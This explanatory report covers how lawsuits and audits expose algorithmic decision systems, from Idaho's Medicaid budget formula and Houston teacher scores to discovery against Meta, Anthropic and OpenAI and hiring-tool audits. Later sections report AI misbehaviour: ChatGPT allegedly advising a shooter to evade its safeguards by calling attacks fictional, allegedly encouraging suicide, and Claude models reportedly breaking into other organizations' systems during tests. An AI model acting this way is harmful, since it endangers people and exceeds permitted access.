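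Snow estimated that up to 10% of participants got inadequate budgets, and a program manager said about 15% might need an increase. The state answered that the average participant spent less than her budget. Winmill rightly found this unconvincing. Suppose ten people each get $30,000, but nine need $27,000 and the tenth needs $40,000. On average they need only $28,300, but one person is $10,000 short.

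State staff used to be able to reconsider a budget, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. This shows that staff often disagreed with the formula when they looked at a person's circumstances. The share of all budgets that were too low may have been different, because the people whose budgets were reconsidered, like the patients who appealed UnitedHealth's denials, were probably not typical.

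In depositions, Eppink asked officials to explain how an assessment became a dollar figure. Each said that somebody else knew, and the referrals eventually led back to people he had already asked. None could say why the formula had cut some budgets so severely. The depositions showed that the people running the program didn't understand it, which source code alone could not have shown.

The program manager testified that the state had meant to test the formula regularly but had stopped all testing and improvement during the lawsuit on its lawyers' advice. The lawyers may have worried that unfavorable results would help the other side.

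### The 2016 ruling

On March 28, 2016, Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and violated due process. He relied mostly on what state employees had admitted. Eppink told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that the participants' experts had gone further and found "fundamental statistical flaws" in the formula's structure. Winmill did not resolve the experts' dispute about how to repair the formula and told the two sides to work out a plan.

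Winmill also objected to the appeals process. State managers would raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the law nor the agency had defined, and they didn't have to give reasons when they refused. Participants couldn't use their completed booklets from one of the questionnaires at their hearings, because its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared unauthorized copying. A few points in that booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill held that people must be able to use the parts they needed to challenge a cut, and suggested a protective order that would let them see their own booklets while protecting the copyright.

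The two sides had already agreed to give participants and the general public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget formulas, including future ones. Their agreement took effect through the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016). If the participants had accepted the confidentiality agreement in 2012, they might have learned just as much about their own budgets, but nobody else would have.

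Eppink's team spent more than $40,000 on three experts and worked over 2,000 hours to win the ruling and a settlement, a small fraction of what the much broader Brookdale case took.

### Ten years without a replacement

Under a wider settlement that the court approved in January 2017, Idaho agreed to build a new budget system, with a goal of finishing in two years. It chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. In 2021, the participants' lawyers asked the state to let people see the manual that assessors use to score them. The association refused, although it sold the manual on its website for $130.

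In April 2023, while the court was considering the dispute, the association gave notice that it would not renew its contract. That August, a magistrate judge ruled that the state could not keep the manual from everyone who wanted to appeal a cut. Without the manual, she wrote in the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2023), the assessment would remain "a black box". The association still refused to let participants see the manual under any circumstances, so Idaho had to look for another system.

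Winmill found the state in contempt in March 2025 because it had missed a June 2022 deadline and delayed the new system without asking him for more time. But he did not blame it for choosing an assessment with a secret manual. The participants' own lawyers had been in the group that evaluated the options, and apparently nobody had foreseen the problem. After 13 years on the case, he wrote in *Memorandum Decision & Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025) that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements like this.

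In January 2026, the state was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). Until a new system is ready, the lawsuit lets each participant keep her highest budget since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Oregon

Arkansas uses Medicaid money to pay for aides who help people with disabilities at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and recommended up to eight hours of care a day. According to *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019), the state then switched to an algorithm, and most people could get no more than five hours. Some developed bedsores or were left lying in their own waste.

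The state called its method the Resource Utilization Groups system. Such a system uses assessment answers to put people in groups that are supposed to need similar amounts of care, and the group determines the hours. If one group gets 20 hours a week and the next gets 30, someone who needs almost as much help as people in the higher group can get ten fewer hours because of a single answer.

The answers can also lead to the wrong result. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) reports that the program reduced one amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". That answer may have been literally correct, but a nurse in the room would have known that a missing foot didn't mean the patient needed less help.

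Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued in federal court after Arkansas reduced their care, according to a 2016 order by Judge Marshall. In a separate state case, Ledgerwood and others challenged the rule that introduced the algorithm. They said the algorithm had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%. A judge temporarily blocked the rule, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017 (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). At that stage, the residents had to show only that they were likely to win. The courts invalidated the algorithm after nearly three years of litigation.

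Arkansas then introduced another assessment, which nurses again carried out with some discretion over hours. About 30% of the people in the program lost their eligibility when the state reassessed them, although the eligibility criteria hadn't changed and their health hadn't improved. Richardson and colleagues also describe how officials replaced the word "algorithm" with "tiering logic" and left the tiering logic out of the public notice the state must give before adopting a rule. Legislators held hearings after complaints, and several wanted to cancel the contracts with the companies involved.

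Disability Rights Oregon sued in April 2017 after sudden cuts to the state's disability services and discovered a much simpler cause. The state had written a 30% reduction in everyone's hours directly into its assessment tool. This design made the objective fairly plain, since no estimate of individual needs would produce the same percentage cut for everybody. The state had no legal justification and knew about the Idaho ruling, so it quickly agreed to restore people's hours and return to the earlier version of the tool.

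### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district began using a program called EVAAS to evaluate teachers in the 2011–12 school year. The software company SAS owned it and calculated the scores. EVAAS is a value-added model, which tries to measure how much a teacher contributed to her students' progress on standardized tests. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the basic calculation, which compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error.

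The district sorted the results into five ratings, and anything below −2 counted as "well below" average. If the standard error was 1.5 points, a teacher whose students fell 2.97 points behind the state average would score −1.98 and get the second-lowest rating. A teacher whose students fell 3.03 points behind would score −2.02 and get the lowest. The teachers' expert testified that such a small gap meant nothing, but it could affect a teacher's job.

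The district said the scores were only one factor in decisions about teachers, but its own documents made that hard to believe. In 2012 it added poor value-added results to its reasons for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. About 20% to 25% of these teachers left each year from 2011 to 2014, far fewer than the 85% the district wanted.

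The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and several teachers sued on April 30, 2014. They asked the district for the algorithms and software in discovery and through requests under the Texas public records law. The district refused both times, saying that the material was a trade secret and that the district did not have it. Workday later made a similar argument about its customers' data. The Houston district was making decisions about people's jobs with scores it had no means of checking, and it admitted that it did not verify or audit them.

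### The failed replication

The teachers' expert had much more access to the computer code than any teacher could have, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. He testified that to do so he would have needed the program's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, which SAS treated as secret. He had much less access than the experts who read Yardi's code.

To check her score, a teacher would have needed the test results of other teachers' students as well as the code, because her score depended on those students' progress. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores too. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility".

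SAS may have calculated every score correctly, and the expert may have failed to replicate them only because he lacked some of the rules. But neither the district nor a teacher facing dismissal could rule out a data-entry mistake or a software bug.

Smith compared the teacher's position to that of two air traffic controllers in a 1982 case. The government had fired them over drug tests, and they couldn't have the samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court found this unfair even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. On May 4, 2017, Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural due process claim, which concerned their chance to find and correct errors.

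Smith rejected the other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too unreliable for the district to use. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher who gave evidence for the teachers, later wrote that the court found a violation of due process. Smith's opinion reads that way in places, but formally he only allowed the due process claim to go to trial.

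There was no trial. In October 2017, the district agreed to stop using the method and pay $237,000 toward the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 but had been considering other value-added models and possibly a return to EVAAS. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said that no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. SAS kept its trade secrets, and outsiders still couldn't recalculate a teacher's score.

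### Why public bodies had to explain more

To decide how much explanation a government owes, courts weigh three things: how much the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and whether better procedures would prevent it, and what those procedures would cost the government. Each gives a court reason to examine the formula. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs had only contract claims left, so the judge had no such reason.

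Due process also made disclosure part of the remedy in Idaho, because participants needed the formula to challenge their budgets, not just to prepare for trial. The state would have owed them an explanation even if it had calculated every budget correctly.

Idaho and Houston both refused public records requests by citing trade secrets, and Idaho's formula became public only because people sued. Public records laws still gave the Idaho participants something to bargain for, since the settlement declared that certain exemptions from disclosure did not apply to the budget formulas. Nobody could have asked Cigna or RealPage for the same concession, because records laws don't cover a private company's internal papers.

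Who owned the formula probably mattered as much as the law. State employees wrote Idaho's formula, so the state could hand it over and the participants' lawyers could question its author. The Houston district had only the scores. Smith did not think due process entitled teachers to SAS's trade secrets. If a secret algorithm made a fair hearing impossible, he wrote, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

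### What carries over to private companies

The methods used in Idaho would work against any company that has to answer discovery. Even without the source code, a lawyer can ask how many records the developers threw out, whose data were missing, when anyone last tested the program, and which employee can explain a particular result. The answers could be very useful in a case like Brookdale's.

The constitutional right to due process generally does not apply to private parties, because it limits governments. A private insurer, landlord or employer owes people an explanation only if a statute, a contract or some other rule requires one. When a company sells an algorithm to a public body, a court may let the company keep it secret but stop the government from relying on it. The company then has to choose between disclosing the algorithm and losing the business. The association that owned Idaho's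 replacement assessment gave up the business.

Missing evidence also has different effects in the two kinds of lawsuit. In Houston, the expert's failure to reproduce the scores helped the teachers by showing that they couldn't defend themselves. The job seekers suing Workday have the burden of proof, so every rating they can't obtain weakens their case.

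## Generative AI developers and their training data, chat logs and safety decisions

Anyone who opened the hidden spreadsheet cells containing Idaho's budget formula could see how many dollars each answer added. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can't be read this way. Outsiders learn about their design mainly from reports the developers choose to publish. Since 2023, authors, news organizations and bereaved families have sued the developers, and some of their lawyers have obtained internal messages, data records and millions of users' conversations.

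### Why reading the weights reveals little

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. To continue "The capital of France is", it turns the words into long lists of numbers and combines them with its weights, which are numbers set during training. It repeats this through dozens of layers, then scores every word or part of a word that could come next. "Paris" gets the highest score, but no single weight contains that fact. A large model has billions of weights, and each can affect answers on many unrelated subjects.

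A weight in a generative AI model, such as 0.0137, has no label to explain it, unlike the $8,881.87 in Idaho's spreadsheet, which was the amount for one woman's living situation. The source code doesn't help much either, because the same code would produce a different model if engineers used different training text. Researchers can trace some behavior to patterns inside a model, but the work is slow and doesn't produce a list of rules that a judge could read.

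An expert can learn more by running the model on test prompts. If a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice, the expert could check how often it gives similar advice to others. But the tests wouldn't show whether an engineer had warned about the problem before the model's release, or who decided to release it anyway. That evidence is in emails, test reports and meeting notes.

### Meta's messages about pirated books

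In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta in 2023 for training its Llama models on their books without permission. Such copying is legal if it is "fair use", which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The authors also wanted to know where Meta had got the books.

In filings that became public in January 2025, authors suing Meta said its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved AI training on LibGen, an online collection of millions of pirated books (Bloomberg Law, *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say*, 2025). The filings also described worries inside Meta about using "a dataset we know to be pirated". According to the filings, an employee had admitted to removing copyright information from the LibGen files, which the authors called an effort to conceal infringement.

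The authors' lawyers chose these passages, and the motive they gave for removing the copyright information is their interpretation. Engineers also delete repeated boilerplate to keep a model from learning it. Zuckerberg's approval is harder to explain innocently if the filings describe it accurately.

Meta had tried to keep this material sealed. Judge Vince Chhabria called its requests "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to avoid bad press (Whitford, *US judge chides Meta for 'preposterous' sealing requests*, 2025). On January 8, Chhabria (2025) gave Meta five days to submit a narrower request and warned that he would unseal everything if that one was also unreasonably broad. The next day, Magistrate Judge Hixson told Meta that its proposed redactions to one of his orders looked "excessive or entirely unwarranted" (*Order re Request for Redactions*, 2025). In April, Chhabria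 rejected most of another set of redactions but let Meta hide the names of some entities involved.

The authors suing Meta also asked for technical and billing records. Meta had downloaded books by torrent, a method in which computers fetch pieces of a file from one another and often pass pieces on. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had each side propose what Meta should hand over and adopted the authors' version, which covered the torrent software's settings, bandwidth logs, and Amazon's invoices for storing and transferring data. Such records can show how much data a company moved and when, even if its managers were careful about what they put in emails.

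Meta withheld some documents as privileged. The authors invoked the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege doesn't protect communications that further a crime or fraud. In *Kadrey letter re crime fraud exception* (2025), their lawyers alleged that Meta "paused" its efforts to license books on April 7, 2023, that it turned to pirated ones, and that its in-house lawyers were involved in the decision. Judge Chhabria agreed to review the documents privately. To get that review, the authors needed only a reasonable, good-faith belief that the documents might reveal evidence that the exception applied.

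The court found that entries by Meta's lawyers in one document were privileged, but that those by an employee who wasn't a lawyer were not. Although he had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", he was only carrying out a business policy. Workday kept its bias tests private because its lawyers had directed them, so whether a company can withhold such records can depend on who directed the work.

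The authors lost their main claim despite the messages. In June 2025, Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that Meta's training on their books was fair use, partly because he considered it "highly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books.

### Anthropic's central library

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed a similar suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, against the company that makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use*, issued on June 23, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic collected books. The judge's public account is more reliable than quotations picked by one side.

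Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It also bought printed books, tore off the bindings, scanned every page and stored the files. It wanted a central library of "all the books in the world" that it could keep "forever", and its engineers assembled training datasets from that library. The pirate sources included Books3, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*.

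Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him stressing that Anthropic kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again. An expert could not have learned this from Claude's weights, because training on a purchased file with exactly the same text would have produced the same model.

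When Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in September 2025, Judge Alsup had already published his ruling, whereas the RealPage settlements left no judge's findings about the software. In January 2026, the court in the Anthropic case was still deciding which filings on class certification, fair use and discovery to seal, in its *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026).

The public has learned much more from these two cases about where the books came from than about how they affected the models. Copyright law concerns copying, so the lawyers had little reason to ask, for example, how much worse Claude or Llama would write without novels.

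### How 20 million conversations became evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023. A federal court in New York now handles the case together with suits by other news organizations and by authors. The plaintiffs want to know what OpenAI trained its models on and how often ChatGPT repeats their work word for word, which the parties call regurgitation.

To answer the first question, their experts had to search the training data in a "sandbox" that OpenAI had proposed, a single room in San Francisco with laptops supplied by OpenAI. To answer the second, they needed ChatGPT's logs, which record what users typed and what the program replied.

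OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. It told the court that it compresses them for storage and can't search their text without first decompressing them (OpenAI, 2025). The two sides therefore negotiated the size of a sample. In May 2025 the news organizations proposed 1.4 billion conversations, and in June OpenAI offered 20 million. The news organizations asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. That August, they picked nearly 20 million conversations from a list that gave details such as dates but not the text.

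A sample of chat logs can mislead if users delete some kinds of conversation more often than others. Suppose people who use ChatGPT to read paywalled articles delete half their conversations, while everyone else deletes a tenth. The remaining logs would then show only about 56% of the true rate of copying (0.5 ÷ 0.9). In May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). People also delete conversations about their health or marriages, so the deletions alone don't show how far the remaining logs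 understate copying.

### The privacy objection

In October 2025, the news organizations demanded the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only conversations related to their work. The plaintiffs estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample. For the rest, OpenAI proposed giving them statistics on how people used ChatGPT.

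OpenAI was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the chat logs, but it argued that this didn't make them anonymous in any useful sense, because people tell ChatGPT about their finances, immigration status and relationships. If a woman writes that she is the only dentist in a small town and plans to leave her husband, deleting her name won't protect her. The users were not parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object.

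OpenAI also accused the court of inconsistency because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' conversations with OpenAI's models. The comparison is fair on privacy, but the Times had also claimed journalists' legal protection for their reporting, which most ChatGPT users couldn't claim.

In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and in December she refused to reconsider. She cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, where the court had required Anthropic to produce a whole sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample.

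On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld her orders. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them, as the law firm Jones Walker explains: the sample was a tiny part of the logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see what remained. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted" their words to the company.

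That last reason is weak, because someone who tells a chatbot a secret hasn't agreed to show it to the Times' lawyers. The better argument for the orders is relevance. OpenAI's search would have found copied passages, but it might have missed a conversation in which ChatGPT summarized an article so well that the user never visited the newspaper's website. Conversations that have nothing to do with news are relevant too, because OpenAI's own fair use defense depends on how people use ChatGPT.

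### What the logs have shown

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In November 2025, she had ordered the company to disclose in-house lawyers' communications about deleting data from LibGen, because those communications could show whether any infringement was willful.

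The first results became public in September 2026, when OpenAI asked for summary judgment. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation in the 20 million conversations. It also lists the rates that the news organizations' experts found. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes a figure for books.

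| Analysis | Share of logs | Per billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, news articles | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 20 |
| OpenAI's upper figure, books | 0.00007% | 700 |

The Intercept's rate would amount to less than half a conversation in 20 million. Its expert must therefore have searched more logs or counted individual replies instead of whole conversations.

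Chance could easily have produced 15 or 35 cases instead of 24, but either number would still be tiny. At OpenAI's rate, though, 20 billion conversations would include about 24,000 with copied text. The copied passages seem to have been short, since the longest two that OpenAI mentions in the logs had 29 and 43 words.

The experts also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 replies. He then used prompts designed to force copying and got an average of 2.3% of the text of 19 articles. The plaintiffs' experts ran more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models the public can't use. According to OpenAI, they extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of the plaintiffs' works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works.

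OpenAI presents these percentages as proof that copying is rare. But the news organizations are suing over more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, so 2.6% could be as many as 280,000 works. The tests therefore suggest that the models stored fragments of many articles, although ordinary users rarely see them.

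### The dispute over missing logs

On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample, which they say is unreliable. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the plaintiffs had selected, and removed so much from the rest that the logs were "unusable". They also want the court to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying and to tell the jury so.

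The plaintiffs' most serious accusation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. In September 2024, OpenAI said it had no efficient tool for searching its training data. In May 2025, its witness Vincent Monaco swore that it would have to design a custom system to search large numbers of logs. The court later ordered a second deposition of Monaco because he was poorly prepared for the first. According to the plaintiffs, he admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could run such searches and had already searched for their content. Fact discovery had ended six weeks earlier.

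The public copy of the motion blacks out the testimony, so outsiders can't check whether Monaco admitted as much as the plaintiffs claim. Compression is also a much weaker complaint than deletion, because OpenAI can reverse compression. OpenAI was still relying on the sample in September.

Regurgitation would probably still be rare even if the sample were badly skewed. If the true rate were 100 times as high as OpenAI's figure, about one conversation in 8,300 would include copied text. The total number of such conversations would be much larger, however, which could matter for damages. Neither side's count of verbatim passages measures how often ChatGPT paraphrases an article closely enough to replace it.

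### The suits over suicide and delusion

The copyright plaintiffs have had years of discovery. The people suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety started later, and their public filings are still mostly allegations.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, but they didn't have OpenAI's records of how it tested the model or why it decided to release it.

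Other families brought similar suits. In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases and pause them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases discussed in the coordination request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

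In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states accuse the company of promising safety while rushing out models without enough testing. The complaints draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's public admissions about AI agents that misbehaved. These are reasons to investigate, but no court has yet tested the claim that OpenAI's safety promises were false.

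Discovery could show directly what a developer knew about a model's risks and how it responded. Suppose OpenAI's staff had found before a release that a model's safeguards weakened in long conversations. The test report would show that the company knew, and later emails would show whether anyone proposed a delay and why managers accepted or rejected it.

### Sworn testimony about a safety review

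Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's shift away from its nonprofit origins, and the case also produced some evidence on release decisions. At the trial in May 2026, the court saw a video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

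Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than a complaint because she worked at the top of the company and risked prosecution if she lied. It is still one person's account, though, and she now runs a competing AI company. Emails from the lawyers could confirm or contradict her. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month, but the case wasn't about the safety board, so the verdict doesn't settle whether she was right. Her testimony also doesn't establish whether skipping the review made the model more dangerous.

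### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI for negligence. The company has acknowledged that it banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police to the banned account.

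OpenAI asked a federal court in California to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, and set December 8 for their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions and withheld, for now, the conversations about weapons and explosives. The plaintiffs had wanted to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley considered ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a troubled minor central to the case.

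OpenAI cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law to justify secrecy. Corley pointed out that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of people's electronic messages, but Corley found that the company hadn't shown the law applied to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, developers will find it harder to use that law to withhold users' conversations.

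That fall, the magazine *Mother Jones* had already published some of the exchanges, citing unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional. The full logs will let outsiders check that account and see whether ChatGPT refused at other times.

The logs can't show why OpenAI didn't call the police in June 2025 or how a banned user returned. To find out, the plaintiffs will need OpenAI's records of the account review, its rules for contacting the police, and testimony from the people who made the decision.

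## What audits outside court have shown

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs had to sue OpenAI to get its records, but some companies show outsiders similar material without a lawsuit. In a voluntary audit, outsiders examine an algorithm on terms the company has agreed to, while a mandated audit is required by law. Voluntary audits have given researchers source code, internal manuals and the unpublished reasoning of AI models, and in 2026 one test revealed behavior that no plaintiff could have known to sue over.

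### What the two sides agree on

An audit agreement sets which questions the auditor will try to answer, what she may examine, who pays her and what she may publish. If the company rejects a question, she can only turn down the work, because she can't ask a judge to overrule the company.

Some companies agree to give outside investigators broad access. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for only eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

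### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column gives examples of questions an auditor might answer with each kind.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can enter inputs and study the outputs | Does a score fall if only the applicant's graduation year changes? |
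| Grey-box | Some inner workings, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close was the model to giving another answer? |
| White-box | The whole system, including its weights | What happens inside the model before it makes a false statement? |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, results of internal tests | What did the company know before release? |

Writers define these terms differently, so "grey-box access" in an audit report could mean two quite different things. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, instructions and records of actions that a business has when it runs another company's model. According to the same paper, a regulator who arrives after an accident typically has only black-box access and needs the model owner's cooperation to get more.

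*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box testing, because it produces evidence about the actual system and not just a description of it. An auditor can put the same résumé through a program thousands of times with small changes. To do that with human recruiters, she would have to gather them all and watch them work. The paper also warns that very broad access could expose a company's secrets or help attackers.

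Black-box testing easily misses rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 typical prompts will miss the problem about nine times in ten. She would need roughly 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Internal complaints or test results, which only outside-the-box access includes, might lead her to it in an afternoon.

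### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics, a startup, sold employers a set of 12 online games for screening job applicants. An employer's best workers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, played the games, and Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their play from other people's. Applicants then played the same games, and the model sorted them into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended". The company promised that every model it released met the four-fifths rule for sex and for race and ethnicity.

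In 2020 pymetrics let computer scientists from Northeastern University check that promise, as Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The terms protected the auditors fairly well. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in full, before it saw the findings. It had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed that problem publicly. It could review their drafts, but they had the final say. The secrecy terms covered only source code, data and internal manuals. The auditors also put the contract and budget online and didn't tell pymetrics which tests they planned.

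The auditors received eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template and seven were from real projects for employers, but only one of the seven included its full data. The auditors worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics had set up. Afterward, they watched one of the company's employees build and release a model to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

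| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code test the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes |
| Do the models use sex or race as inputs? | No |
| Could an employer get a biased model through by supplying skewed data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could pymetrics' own staff release an unchecked model? | The software allowed it, but manual reviews made it unlikely |
| Does the handling of missing data distort the test? | Not substantially |

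The fourth answer is the most useful because the auditors found a gap in the software behind pymetrics' documented process. The code let an employee skip the bias test and upload a model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second employee's review.

The auditors had good reason to worry about missing data. When someone skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median of all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent them. The auditors retested one model with several other ways of filling gaps, and the results hardly changed. That model met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile, which gives little assurance to an employer that wants to interview only the top tenth of applicants.

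The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or look at combined groups such as Black women. They didn't examine whether the games measured anything that matters in a job, or audit the checks that pymetrics ran on real applicants after releasing a model. An applicant who sued would care most about those last two subjects. The auditors also assumed that the company was acting in good faith, and pymetrics picked the sample projects, five of them at random.

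Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The paper states that they didn't alter the audit's methods or results, and the published contract makes that easier to believe. The audit is good evidence that, in the summer of 2020, one company's standard code did what the company promised, but it isn't evidence that the company's customers hired fairly.

### HireVue and the use of an audit as advertising

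HireVue, which sells software for recorded job interviews, hired ORCAA, an auditing firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its assessments. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. In the same announcement, it said it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces, a practice critics had objected to for years.

Critics objected that HireVue made a limited audit sound like approval of its products in general, not that ORCAA had reached the wrong answer. ORCAA had looked at one use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and had worked largely by asking the people affected what worried them. Readers of the announcement could easily have thought that ORCAA had also tested the facial analysis. To check, they had to request the report from HireVue and accept limits on sharing it.

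The pymetrics auditors had kept the right to speak about unfavorable results, so they could correct a misleading press release. An auditor without that right may be unable to correct her client's summary of her work. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined the early hiring audits and the incentives behind them. Those incentives are awkward even for an honest auditor, because the vendor chooses her and other vendors who might hire her next can see how she treated this one.

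### New York City's mandated audits

A law could take away a company's control over whether an audit happens and what the public sees. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use automated tools in hiring must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool, or face civil penalties.

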